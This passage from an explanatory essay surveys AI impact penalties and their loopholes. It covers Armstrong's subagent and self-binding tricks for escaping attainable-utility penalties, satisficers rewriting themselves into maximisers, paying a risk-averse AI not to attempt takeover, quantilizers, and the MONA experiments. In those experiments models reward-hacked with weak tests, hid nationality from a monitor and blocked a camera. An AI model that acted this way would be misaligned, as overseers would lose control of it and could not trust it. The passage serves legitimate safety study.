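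## Whose ability counts when an agent delegates or binds itself

In the building with the changed passwords, people lost abilities while the system kept its own. An agent's ability can also stay the same while something it has made becomes powerful. V* describes what one particular agent could do, and every AUP penalty compares two values of V*. If the agent passes ability on to a machine, or nominally gives it up, V* no longer includes that ability.

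Suppose the courier builds a robot, programs it to take over the town's deliveries, and then stays at home. She can't give it new orders. Soon nobody can send a parcel without the robot, but the courier herself is no more able to achieve most goals than she was before.

Stuart Armstrong, who had designed several impact penalties, analyzed this problem in a series of posts in early 2020 and combined them in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. He called the robot a *subagent*, a second agent that the first creates and that acts on its own.

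### The agent alone and the agent with its subagent

Armstrong began with a general form that covers both AUP and relative reachability:

Penalty = Σₖ wₖ f(Vₖ(s) − Vₖ(b))

Here s is the state the agent is in, and b is the baseline, the state it would be in if it had done nothing. Vₖ is the best the agent could do for goal k, and wₖ is the weight of that goal. The function f turns the difference in Vₖ between s and b into a penalty. Choosing f(x) = max(x, 0) penalizes only gains in ability, f(x) = −min(x, 0) penalizes only losses, and f(x) = |x| penalizes both.

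Now add a subagent. Let v(π, ρ) be the reward for goal k if the agent follows policy π and the subagent follows policy ρ. The agent wrote the subagent's program, so what the subagent does may depend on what the agent does. Write σ(π) for the subagent's response to π. Armstrong then defined two quantities, which he called *excess power*:

Agent alone: max over π of v(π, σ(π)) − V(b)

Agent and subagent together: max over π and ρ of v(π, ρ) − V(b)

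The measure of the agent's ability alone holds the subagent's program σ fixed and varies only the agent's policy π. The joint measure also varies the subagent's policy ρ, as if both wanted only goal k. The joint figure can never be smaller, because every pair (π, σ(π)) is also one of the pairs (π, ρ).

Suppose goal k is growing vegetables, and the courier could reach 40 if she had never built anything. The robot is strong enough to reach 90.

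| The robot | Best she could do | Best both could do | Her excess power | Joint excess power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digs whenever she asks | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Ignores her and never digs | 40 | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| Ignores her, never digs and has her spade | 1 | 90 | −39 | 50 |

Her penalty for gains is 50 with an obedient robot and zero with a disobedient one, though the two robots are equally strong. Her own excess power is at most the excess power she and the robot have together, so keeping hers low does not limit what they could do together. The same inequality helps the designers when they penalise losses. If she and the robot together fell 10 short of the baseline, she alone would fall at least 10 short, so she would be penalised for at least as much as the pair had lost.

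Designers who penalise gains do keep one kind of control. The courier's best policy for growing vegetables is at least as good for that purpose as whatever she actually does, so

v(actual policies) − V(b) ≤ her excess power.

If the two actually grow many more vegetables than the baseline, she incurs a penalty. Armstrong described this as a change from "do not have the power to do this" to "do not do this". The second rule is much weaker, because the point of limiting power was to avoid having to list what the agent must not do.

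### The red button

Armstrong's example is a small grid with two buttons. The agent earns 1 point when any robot first steps on the blue button. The auxiliary goal, used only to measure ability, is to have a robot step on the red button. The agent starts eight steps from the red button, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its attainable utility for that goal is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Its designers penalise any higher value.

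The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so a heavily penalised agent takes a winding route of 28 turns, which reduces the value of its point to about 0.05. The parts of a second robot lie next to the agent, and that robot can go down the short corridor in nine turns. If the agent takes ten turns to build the robot, the button is reached after 19 turns and the agent's point is worth 0.14.

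When the second robot is one step from the red button, it could press the button on the next turn, so the pair's attainable utility is 0.9 and their excess power is 0.47. The agent is still eight steps away, and its own excess power is zero. If the robot would turn aside when the agent shouted "go south", the agent could press the button through the robot and would be penalized for the full 0.47. It therefore avoids the penalty only if it gives up control of the robot.

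A penalty on gains gives the agent a reason to make machines that it can't call back, while a penalty on losses has the opposite effect. In another of Armstrong's grids there is only one set of legs, and an agent that gives them to an independent robot is penalized because it can no longer reach the red button. If it gives them to an obedient robot, it loses no ability and isn't penalized. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) similarly predicts that penalties which preserve an agent's flexibility will lead it to build only subagents it can easily stop or redirect, but warns that an unstoppable subagent can be the winning move in some competitive situations.

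The original AUP penalty counts gains and losses alike, so the agent has to avoid both. In Armstrong's example, it does this by giving its legs to a robot that will go to the red button when ordered, but always takes exactly eight turns to get there. The agent's attainable utility stays at 0.43, while the robot can do anything that still lets it carry out the order in exactly eight turns.

### What the agent would have done otherwise

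So far the baseline has been a world in which the agent never acted. Turner's own-goal equations instead compare each action with a single step of inaction, which makes the loophole simpler. An agent that does nothing matches this baseline exactly, so its penalty is zero. Once the subagent exists, the agent can do nothing forever without penalty while the subagent acts freely.

Designers could then catch the agent only while it was building. Armstrong's agent avoids this by programming the robot to wait for two turns after it starts. When the robot starts, the agent could still walk straight to the red button, so its attainable utility hasn't changed.

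The full version of AUP compares the two futures after several further steps, which only partly helps. If those steps follow a policy other than inaction, the subagent can protect the agent's ability while the agent follows that policy and do as it likes otherwise. The agent then releases the subagent by standing still. If the further steps are inaction, the subagent can't distinguish the hypothetical case from the real one. Armstrong argued that the comparison then amounts to the baseline of never having acted.

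His results for a subagent that the agent has managed to build were as follows.

| What designers penalise | Compared with one step of inaction | Compared with never having acted |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whatever the agent's abilities | Agent escapes | Agent doesn't escape |
| The agent's losses of ability | Agent escapes | Agent doesn't escape |
| The agent's gains in ability | Agent escapes | Agent mostly escapes |

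*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, repeats the contrast between gains and losses. It adds that a subagent doesn't affect a penalty on changes in the world, but on Armstrong's analysis this is true only in the right-hand column. Relative reachability, which penalises losses, can therefore still work when there are subagents, with the right baseline. AUP can't in the case that matters most to Turner. Armstrong remarked that the reverse would have been better.

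He was less sure that an agent could always build a suitable subagent. When there are many auxiliary goals, the subagent has to leave the agent's ability at each of them unchanged, and building it uses parts and energy. He thought a capable agent would probably manage, since he had found ways to do it in simple cases. Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds where the agent had nothing to build a subagent from, so their results don't show whether it could.

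### Odysseus at the mast

An agent can do this without a helper. Armstrong's general explanation was that these penalties depend on what the agent could do in future, so an agent that can restrict its own future actions can change V*.

Odysseus wanted to hear the sirens, whose song drew sailors onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Suppose someone had penalised him for becoming more able to reach the sirens. If he had been untied, the penalty would have grown as the ship came closer. Because he was tied up, he could pass within a few yards of them without penalty, since no choice still open to him would take him there. Similarly, an agent in the grid that disables its own ability to turn can walk down the short corridor past the red button without penalty.

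Odysseus's ropes made him safer, and people might welcome an agent that restricted its own actions. But the agent chooses the restrictions, so it can rule out the actions that the penalty measures and keep the ones its plan requires. Turner's monitoring machine, which steps in only when the agent stops making paperclips, is a restriction of this kind.

Armstrong imagined an extreme version of this idea, in which the agent sits in a box inside its own subagent. The subagent is committed to obeying the agent if the agent ever speaks, but the agent never will. The result is in effect the original agent with fewer restrictions.

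### Does the agent have a motive?

Turner hoped that the own-goal penalty would remove the reason for such tricks. If a subagent restricts the agent so that none of its actions is better than doing nothing, the penalty vanishes, but the agent also loses its ability to do better at its own goal. He therefore questioned why the agent would build the subagent.

Armstrong answered that the actions in the equation are the first agent's actions only. The subagent can cripple the first agent, so that nothing the first agent does makes any difference, and then pursue R as hard as possible. The first agent's goal is for R to be high, regardless of which agent makes it high.

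The courier with a single parcel could avoid the whole penalty by delegating. The reward is 100, whoever carries the parcel, and the house is two days' walk away. Under equation 5, the last of Turner's own-goal versions, she incurs a penalty of λ/γ for each day's walk, so with γ = 0.9 the whole trip is worth 81 − 2.11λ. Suppose she can instead spend a day building a robot that walks exactly as fast as she does. That evening she can expect 81, just as she could if she had spent the day in bed, so she incurs no penalty for building it. She then stays at home, also without penalty, and the robot delivers the parcel one day late.

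| Plan | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 78.9 | 59.9 | −130.1 |
| Build the robot and stay at home | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She builds the robot whenever λ is above about 3.8. Turner had advised designers to start with a very heavy penalty and lower it slowly, but here the heavy penalty makes her delegate.

A faster robot would raise the agent's V* on the day the agent finished building it. Armstrong described a way to avoid this increase, which a reader called Ofer had found first. Suppose the agent needs N turns to build the subagent. If it finishes on time, the subagent spends one turn restraining the agent and then pursues R. If the agent pauses for a turn and finishes late, the subagent starts pursuing R at once. Working and pausing then lead to the same expected reward, so the work brings no measurable gain.

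Comparing the courier with someone who had never acted would stop her from using a slow robot to avoid the penalty. As the robot approaches the door, she only has to wait for the reward, so her V* rises from 81 to 100, as if she had walked there herself. But when V* is measured for her own goal, the weak rule "do not do this" applies to the thing she wants. The designers would again be penalising ordinary deliveries, which was the original problem with the own-goal equations.

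Another proposal was to use a random action as the baseline instead of inaction. Standing still would no longer match the baseline, so an agent with a subagent would be penalized unless it gave the subagent random orders. Turner had thought a random action would do as a baseline, but worried about what would happen if the agent could predict it. Someone else suggested averaging over random behaviour instead. The reader who had first proposed a random action then realized that randomness probably wouldn't help when the agent has many possible actions. The courier could give her robot a hundred buttons and program it to deliver the parcel whichever one she pressed, so a random press would work as well as a deliberate one.

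In reply to *Appendix*, an earlier post in Armstrong's series, Turner called this problem the main open challenge left in measuring impact. It had remained after all his other improvements, which he took as some evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder than earlier problems. He was still hopeful, because critics had often declared AUP doomed over problems that turned out to be fixable design choices. Armstrong replied that many inventors of impact measures had also been confident until he broke their measures. He was pleasantly surprised that the limit on losing ability had survived, but expected AUP to fail for superintelligent agents.

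### Counting the helper as well

To penalise the joint excess power directly, designers have to say in advance what counts as a subagent and what it could do. Armstrong pointed out that the agent could use a boulder instead of a robot. Momentum stops a boulder rolling past the red button from turning towards it, just as a program stops a robot. There is no obvious reason to ask what would happen if the robot chose differently without asking the same about the boulder.

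Another drawback of counting everything that could serve a goal is that this includes people. One reader considered dropping the comparison with inaction, so that the agent would be penalized for any high level of ability. He concluded that the agent would then have an incentive to stop people from becoming too good at the measured goals, and he thought this loophole existed because the penalty doesn't distinguish people from subagents. Turner disagreed about the incentive, at least where the agent can observe everything. He thought the change would instead stop people from actually achieving those goals, which designers wouldn't want either.

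Another possible approach is to require every machine the agent makes to carry the same limits. Nayebi assumes this when he extends his safety result to agents that create other agents. But giving a subagent the same objective doesn't necessarily limit it in the same way. Armstrong noted that his subagent has exactly its maker's goal, including the penalty, but the penalty still refers to the maker's abilities. To limit the subagent, the penalty would have to refer to the subagent's own abilities. In Nayebi's design the agent must also wait for a person's approval, which might prevent it from using a subagent to get around its limits if the person understood what it was proposing to build.

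*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) examines the narrower question of whether an agent will build subagents that can't be stopped. In its simulated car factory, an agent can add a second assembly line run by a subagent that either obeys a stop signal or ignores it. An ordinary agent avoids the unstoppable line because it expects to want something else after its owners press a button that changes its goal. An agent designed to be indifferent to the button has no preference between the lines. A further correction restores its preference for the stoppable line, but also gives it a weak incentive to lobby.

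### An agent inside its own world

Another of Turner's readers suspected that these tricks resulted from a deeper fault. The equations place the agent outside its world, receiving states and sending back actions. An agent's decision to bind itself or rewrite its own program is an internal change, so the equations may not include it, even if it greatly increases what the agent will achieve.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, calls such models *dualistic*. They suit someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but whom the game cannot alter. A real agent is *embedded*, meaning that it is smaller than its world, is made of the same stuff, and can change its own parts.

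V* is a dualistic quantity. It is the value of the best policy, whether or not the agent can find that policy. An agent that doubles its memory or learns to plan ten times faster therefore has the same V* as before, unless the designers have included the improvement in their description of the states. They can do this for factual knowledge by including the agent's beliefs, so that an agent that has read the textbook is in a better state. This is much harder for better thinking, because V* already assumes perfect thinking. Yet getting cleverer is surely one of the most obvious ways to become more able to cure cancer.

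Turner replied that if a change in the agent doesn't appear in the model, an agent following an optimal policy can't predict any benefit from the change and won't make it. This is true of the ideal planner in the equations, but a real system that plans imperfectly would still benefit from planning better, and might discover this by trial and error. Turner agreed that the reader's explanation was plausible. He was confused about what the agent's model of itself would be, so he thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem had no clean solution, though he said he hadn't yet thought hard about it.

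Demski and Garrabrant's survey suggests two reasons a repair would be difficult. For an embedded agent, improving itself, designing a successor and building a powerful tool are versions of the same problem, so a penalty that covers one should cover all three. An agent may also create subagents by accident, because searching a rich enough space of programs can turn up one that pursues its own goals. Designers who had to list the subagents would miss any created this way.

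It is hard to define what an agent "could" do when it is certain that it won't do it. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and is certain, from knowing itself, that it will take the $5. The usual way to calculate the value of taking the $10 is to divide by the probability that the agent takes it, which is zero. V* for an auxiliary goal similarly depends on what would happen if the agent pursued a goal it isn't going to pursue. Armstrong's subagents take advantage of this, because their programs commit them to actions in cases that will never arise.

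Later work has made the diagnosis more exact but has not offered a replacement for V*. The standard dualistic model is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment but is not itself computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows rigorously how AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent. Stavrianos's extension of power to games with several agents allows for rivals and partners, but the set of players is fixed at the start, so a robot that the courier builds halfway through isn't one of them.

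## Limiting effort or time horizon instead of ability

An agent can use subagents or self-imposed restrictions to get around a penalty because the penalty depends on what the agent could do. Designers might instead drop the condition about ability and make an agent that doesn't pursue its goal too hard or doesn't look too far ahead. Shah told Turner that he would rather build such an agent, using satisficing or quantilization, than use the own-goal penalty, because he found these methods similar in spirit but simpler and easier to understand.

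### Stopping when the result is good enough

A *satisficer* looks for a result that meets a threshold, not for the best result. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its threshold is an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips, it has met the threshold. A maximiser would go on to make more. If the maximiser's utility stopped rising at ten paperclips, it would keep counting them to become a little surer that it had made ten.

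Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program has a very easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

E[U if the agent is a maximiser] ≥ E[U if the agent is a satisficer]

A maximiser could carry out any strategy the satisficer had in mind at least as well. If that strategy is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite itself as a maximiser, the rewrite is the easier way to a satisfactory result. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless designers ban every variant of this self-rewriting.

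This shows only that the rewrite is one acceptable option, but one of Armstrong's readers found a case where it is the only one. A game-show contestant with a threshold of 9 paperclips tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, below her threshold. A maximiser would turn it down and get 10, so she expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9. The contestant can therefore meet her threshold only by becoming a maximiser before the toss. Another reader pointed out that a satisficer who chose her whole strategy in advance would turn down the 9 without rewriting herself. Armstrong agreed, but concluded that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser.

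The example depends on the threshold applying to the expected number of paperclips. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to the contestant, she expects 8.5 either way and has no reason to rewrite herself. She would also refuse a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which a satisficer with a threshold on the expected number would accept because that number is 10. Armstrong replied that an agent who places no value on extra paperclips is just a maximiser with an upper limit on its utility, so it may go back to counting.

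A threshold also doesn't determine which of the plans that pass it the agent will choose. The hospital agent from the own-goal equations could do research first, worth 9, or treat patients with poor methods, worth 3.33. Both plans pass a threshold of 3, but only the research plan passes a threshold of 5. Taking over the planet to protect the hospital would pass both thresholds too. In a laboratory looking for a first cure, where nothing else earns any reward, every threshold above zero requires years of research, and the threshold doesn't limit how much money and computing power the agent gathers for it. Turner later proved a theorem that satisficers also tend to seek power. A reader of Armstrong's post worried that a satisficer might build a maximising helper that keeps running unsupervised after the satisficer has met its threshold.

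### Making large gains worth little more than small ones

Designers can keep the upper limit on utility and choose its shape more carefully. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from a research organisation, recommends that companies train AI systems to value resources roughly according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the discounted value of payments it expects, and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. With α = 0.01, utility rises as follows.

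| Wealth | Utility |
|---|---|
| $10 | 0.095 |
| $100 | 0.632 |
| $394 | 0.981 |
| $1,000 | 0.99995 |
| The universe | 1 |

Suppose an AI with harmful goals gives itself a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, and thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. Attempting takeover has an expected value of 0.5 to it. A promised payment of x dollars has an expected value of 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)), which is more than 0.5 once x passes 100 × ln 51, or about $393 (Forethought gives about $394). An AI that valued every dollar equally would have to be promised about 98 per cent of the universe before it preferred to cooperate.

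The value of α doesn't have to be exact. If it were 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment would be about $3.94 million, which people might still be able to afford for a very capable system. If α were much too large, the AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come. No value of α helps once the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay it.

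An AI like this always has a reason to prefer one plan to another, because its utility never quite stops rising. It already maximises expected utility, so it has nothing to gain from Armstrong's rewrite. But nothing limits its ability, and other things being equal, it prefers more resources to fewer. Forethought accepts that an AI with no interest in resources might be better, but expects one would be extremely hard to train.

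Left to itself, such an AI would be bad at funding cancer research. If it had $1,000, it would refuse to stake the money on a project with an even chance of returning a million, because keeping the $1,000 has a utility of 0.99995 and the project has an expected utility of 0.5. Forethought proposes paying the AI for taking the risks its employer wants, as hedge funds do with traders who are cautious about their own money. If the employer can't judge the work for five years, and the AI discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year, the payment in the example rises from $394 to about $633. The AI might then work on a cure for a decade, but its utility function covers only its own wealth and doesn't limit what the laboratory becomes able to do.

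### Choosing at random from the best plans

A risk-averse agent still picks whichever plan scores highest. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that doesn't, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced as the *quantilizer*. Her motivating case was an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and might crash it because nobody had included crashes in the agent's utility function.

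The designers start with a distribution of actions they trust, D, such as the actions people would take in the agent's place. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random, in proportion to its probability under D. With q = 1, it imitates people. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that is limited to actions people might conceivably take.

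The safety guarantee rests on a short calculation. The actions the agent keeps had a total probability of q, so it has to multiply their probabilities by 1/q to make them add up to 1. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes this as

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Now let c(a) be the harm that the action does and that the utility function leaves out. If c(a) is never negative, we can multiply both sides by it and add up over all the actions:

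Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent drew from D. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans for running a laboratory. One releases a virus, causing 1,000 units of harm, and the others do no harm. In the worst case, the utility function ranks the harmful plan first.

| Agent | Plans it chooses from | Chance of releasing the virus | Expected harm |
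|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Maximiser | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

The bound is useful only if D is already fairly safe. If people in the agent's place would release the virus one time in ten, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may release it every time.

The bound also depends on c never being negative. Suppose half the plans do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good. The average hidden harm is zero, so 1/q times the average is also zero, but the top tenth might consist entirely of harmful plans. Carey showed that if the hidden effects could be good or bad without limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee, and that if there is a limit on how bad they can be but not on how good, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than anything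 in between.

In 2019, Carey also tested quantilizers on small agents in three small simulated tasks with flawed rewards. One rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish, another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the third was a pinball game in which a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball. In all three, quantilizers did better on the true objective than an agent that maximised the flawed reward. However, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The guarantee covered only the pinball task. When a reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* asked about quantilizers, Forethought replied that training one was still an open problem.

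One attraction of quantilizers for Turner's purposes is that nobody has to define ability. People often read textbooks and hardly ever try to take over the planet, so a quantilizer can read textbooks freely and will very rarely attempt a takeover. It is also less likely than a satisficer to hand its job to a maximiser. If one person in a million would do that, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it at most once in 10,000 decisions on average.

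However, the bound covers only one decision, and long projects involve many. Suppose a disaster takes six steps in a row, and people would take each step one time in ten. A person would then take all six only once in a million attempts, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks each step highest would take all six every time. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to agents that act many times, and shows that finding such a policy isn't much harder than ordinary optimisation. It generalises a version that assumes costs in different rounds are independent, but independence is hard to assume when an agent gathers power by steps that are harmless one at a time.

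If the agent chose a whole ten-year plan in a single draw, the original bound would hold. But the inequality Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q limits good plans as much as bad ones. If one in a million of the plans people would write leads to a cure for cancer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing one. To be confident of a cure, the designers would need a q of about one in a million, and the expected harm could then be a million times that of the plans people would write.

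### Measuring how hard an agent pushes

The value of q sets how hard the agent may select for its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier suggested measuring this by comparing the outcome the agent brought about with the outcomes that would happen by default. The measure depends on the fraction of default outcomes that are at least as good for the goal, and each halving of that fraction counts as one bit of optimisation. If outcomes follow predictably from actions, a quantilizer with q = 1/8 scores at least three bits.

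This measures pursuit rather than ability. A chess champion who resigns on the first move still has the ability to win, but she scores zero bits because every possible outcome is at least as good as losing. With a reliable measure of this kind, designers could limit optimisation directly and ignore ability.

Matt MacDermott and a co-author asked what conditions a good measure should meet. They compared the outcomes to expect by default with the outcomes to expect after the agent's action, and proposed six formal conditions:

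1. A small change in the probabilities or utilities changes the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, its score is the average of their scores, and likewise for any other odds.

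A seventh, informal condition was that the measure should be interesting and not weird. They then proved that the first six hold together only if the measure is expected utility itself, rescaled so that the default scores zero. The simplest example is

(E[u after the action] − E[u by default]) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are two fixed outcomes that set the scale. The six conditions don't contradict one another, but a measure that meets them all adds nothing to expected utility, which is why the two researchers thought it would very probably fail the seventh.

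Limiting this measure would only limit how well the agent does. One reader compared getting a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays better, it counts as more optimisation under condition 5, although the robbery is surely harder.

Other measures don't meet all of the conditions. Yudkowsky's uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it can give the worse of two actions a higher score. Suppose three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. An action that always brings the middle one scores 0.58 bits. An action that brings the best or the worst on a coin toss scores 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is 2 instead of 3. MacDermott and his co-author had tried to fix this by taking the size of the utilities into account, but then adding a terrible outcome that never happens can push the score towards zero. Alex Altair suggested dividing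 the gain in expected utility by the size of the default expected utility, but this breaks condition 3.

The most promising measure came from Scott Garrabrant and gives up only condition 6. It scores an action by the smallest disturbance to the default that would have achieved an equally good result:

min D_KL(p ‖ p′), over every p′ with E[u under p′] ≥ E[u after the action]

Here p is the default distribution of outcomes, p′ is an alternative to it, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose a task succeeds half the time by default. Raising its chance of success to 90 per cent scores 0.74 bits, and raising it to 99 per cent scores 2.33, so a limit of one bit would allow only the smaller increase. The last nine percentage points add more than twice as much to the score as the first forty. This fits Turner's guess that the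 last stretch towards a goal is where an agent would have to take power from people.

But Garrabrant's measure does not count wasted effort, which is a serious flaw in a safety limit. An agent that reaches 90 per cent by working carefully scores 0.74 bits, and so does an agent that reaches 90 per cent and also takes over the planet. Turner's idle paperclip conglomerate shows the same problem, and a limit on optimisation misses it as completely as a limit on output does.

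There is also no way yet to apply these measures to years of work. MacDermott and his co-author thought sequences of actions were the most interesting direction for further research, but hadn't worked out how to add up optimisation over a sequence. Someone would also have to specify what happens by default. If a friend is driving you to an airport, the default might be a driver who turns at random at every junction, but even then you have to identify the driver and remove her intentions from your model of the world. It is much less obvious what ten years of cancer research would look like with one agent's intentions removed.

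### Short-sighted training with long-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes training an agent to be short-sighted and getting the missing foresight from an overseer. Shah, the paper's senior author, thought in 2020 that an AI system limited to short-sighted choices would be useless.

An agent trained with MONA still counts the immediate reward, but approval replaces the discounted value of the next state. It chooses the action with the highest value of

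immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It must not depend on what happens afterwards, because otherwise the agent could learn to earn approval by producing results the overseer doesn't understand.

If the courier with the broken bicycle considers only immediate reward, she delivers ten parcels on foot every day and never repairs it. Suppose her overseer calculates that having a bicycle tomorrow is worth 18 parcels in today's terms, 0.9 times the difference between 200 and 180. The repair now earns 18 and delivering earns 10, so she repairs the bicycle. A far-sighted courier would have made the same choice, but here the overseer has calculated the future value for her.

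Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy of at least two coordinated steps. They proved, in a simple causal model, that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. They then compared the two kinds of training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both.

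| Task | How to cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct tests that are too easy | High measured reward, poor programs | Lower measured reward, better programs |
| Rewrite a loan application without the nationality, then decide on it | Hide the nationality in the wording | Scores higher than is possible without knowing the nationality | Scores about as well as is possible without it |
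| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two | Cheats | Pushes in one block |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the programming task, the model had to write ten tests. It earned up to 1 point for the tests' correctness and up to 1 more for a program that passed them, but nothing for how much of the problem the tests covered. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the training ten times with each method and checked the programs against better tests that the model hadn't seen. Models trained with either method tried the cheating strategy, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

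In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten application. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, but it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

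The monitor contributed less to this result than it seems. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid it. They suspected its earlier training had already made it less likely to mention nationality. The experiment is still good evidence that short-sighted training stops the two steps from working together, but it is weaker evidence of the penalty's effect.

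The camera task is a small grid world. Pushing a block into the hole adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so cheating is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The researchers took the approval from the value function of a policy that already pushed in one block and stopped, so the whole planning problem had been solved before the agent started. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, and longer horizons made cheating more likely. But even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which it did the task well without cheating.

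Farquhar and colleagues also tried to automate the foresight in the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and using the result as the approval. The cheating came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed model to use the applicant's nationality. They concluded that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. In the safest version, the overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the job. A less restrictive version, which they expect to be right in many cases, asks the overseer to predict how useful the step will be if the agent carries on. If the overseer instead waits for the final result and scores each step by it, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

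An agent trained with MONA can still cheat within a single step, and it still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought people could still mostly detect and correct. They meant it for much more capable systems, and they expected it to reduce performance somewhat. Their example of this loss was a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Expert players at first thought the move was a blunder, and an overseer would have been unlikely to approve it in advance.

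MONA allows long projects, because the overseer can look at the results so far and approve the next experiment. Judging a plan is also easier than inventing one, so the agent can do better than its overseer could alone. The overseer might commission a team of researchers to judge each step. The laboratory will still acquire equipment and the agent may acquire skills, so MONA doesn't follow Turner's instruction. But training gives the agent no incentive to acquire means whose purpose the overseer can't see. An overseer who sees no use for the crate of van parts won't approve collecting it, whereas a penalty based on a human-level planner would allow it. The overseer would also withhold approval from an experiment that leads to a cure for reasons only the agent understands.

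## Whether an open-ended goal such as curing cancer requires growing ability

Turner's instruction rules out the gains in equipment and skill that MONA allows. Whether a good plan for curing cancer could do without them depends on which gains count as growing ability.

Neither Turner nor Shah broke the task of curing cancer into steps to see whether it requires growing ability. The breakdown below doesn't come from a published source, and it makes research look tidier than it is, since laboratories repeat and overlap these steps.

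### A cancer programme, step by step

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to find a cure for one type of pancreatic cancer. The agent starts by reading the literature, which increases its knowledge. Most of what it learns is useful only in medicine, although some of it would also help someone make a poison or a virus. It then looks for a mechanism and discovers that these tumour cells die without a particular enzyme. This knowledge is much narrower, and the hospital's researchers will have it too once the agent reports it.

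To find a drug that blocks the enzyme, the agent needs an assay, a laboratory test that shows whether a compound works. The assay has only one use, but the robot that runs it could handle almost any chemical. The hospital can own the robot and decide which jobs it does. Technicians also have to learn the method. Their new skills would be useful in many laboratories, but they belong to the technicians, who can resign or refuse an instruction.

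Money and computing power help with nearly every goal. An agent that controls the account can spend the money on other things, which it can't do if the hospital keeps the money and pays the bills. Computing power is even riskier, because an agent could use it to run copies of itself or to plan better. Renting a fixed number of hours for one calculation gives the agent far less than owning a data centre would.

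Doctors then test the drug on patients. Whoever runs the trial mainly learns whether the drug works, but also gets access to medical records and some influence over what patients do. Finally, the agent publishes the results, which makes other people more able to cure cancer and may hardly change what the agent can do. But publishing also builds the agent's reputation, which makes it easier to raise money and persuade people of other things.

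A ban on every gain in ability would stop the agent's cancer research as soon as it read a useful paper. A narrower rule might forbid only gains in the agent's own ability that help with many goals.

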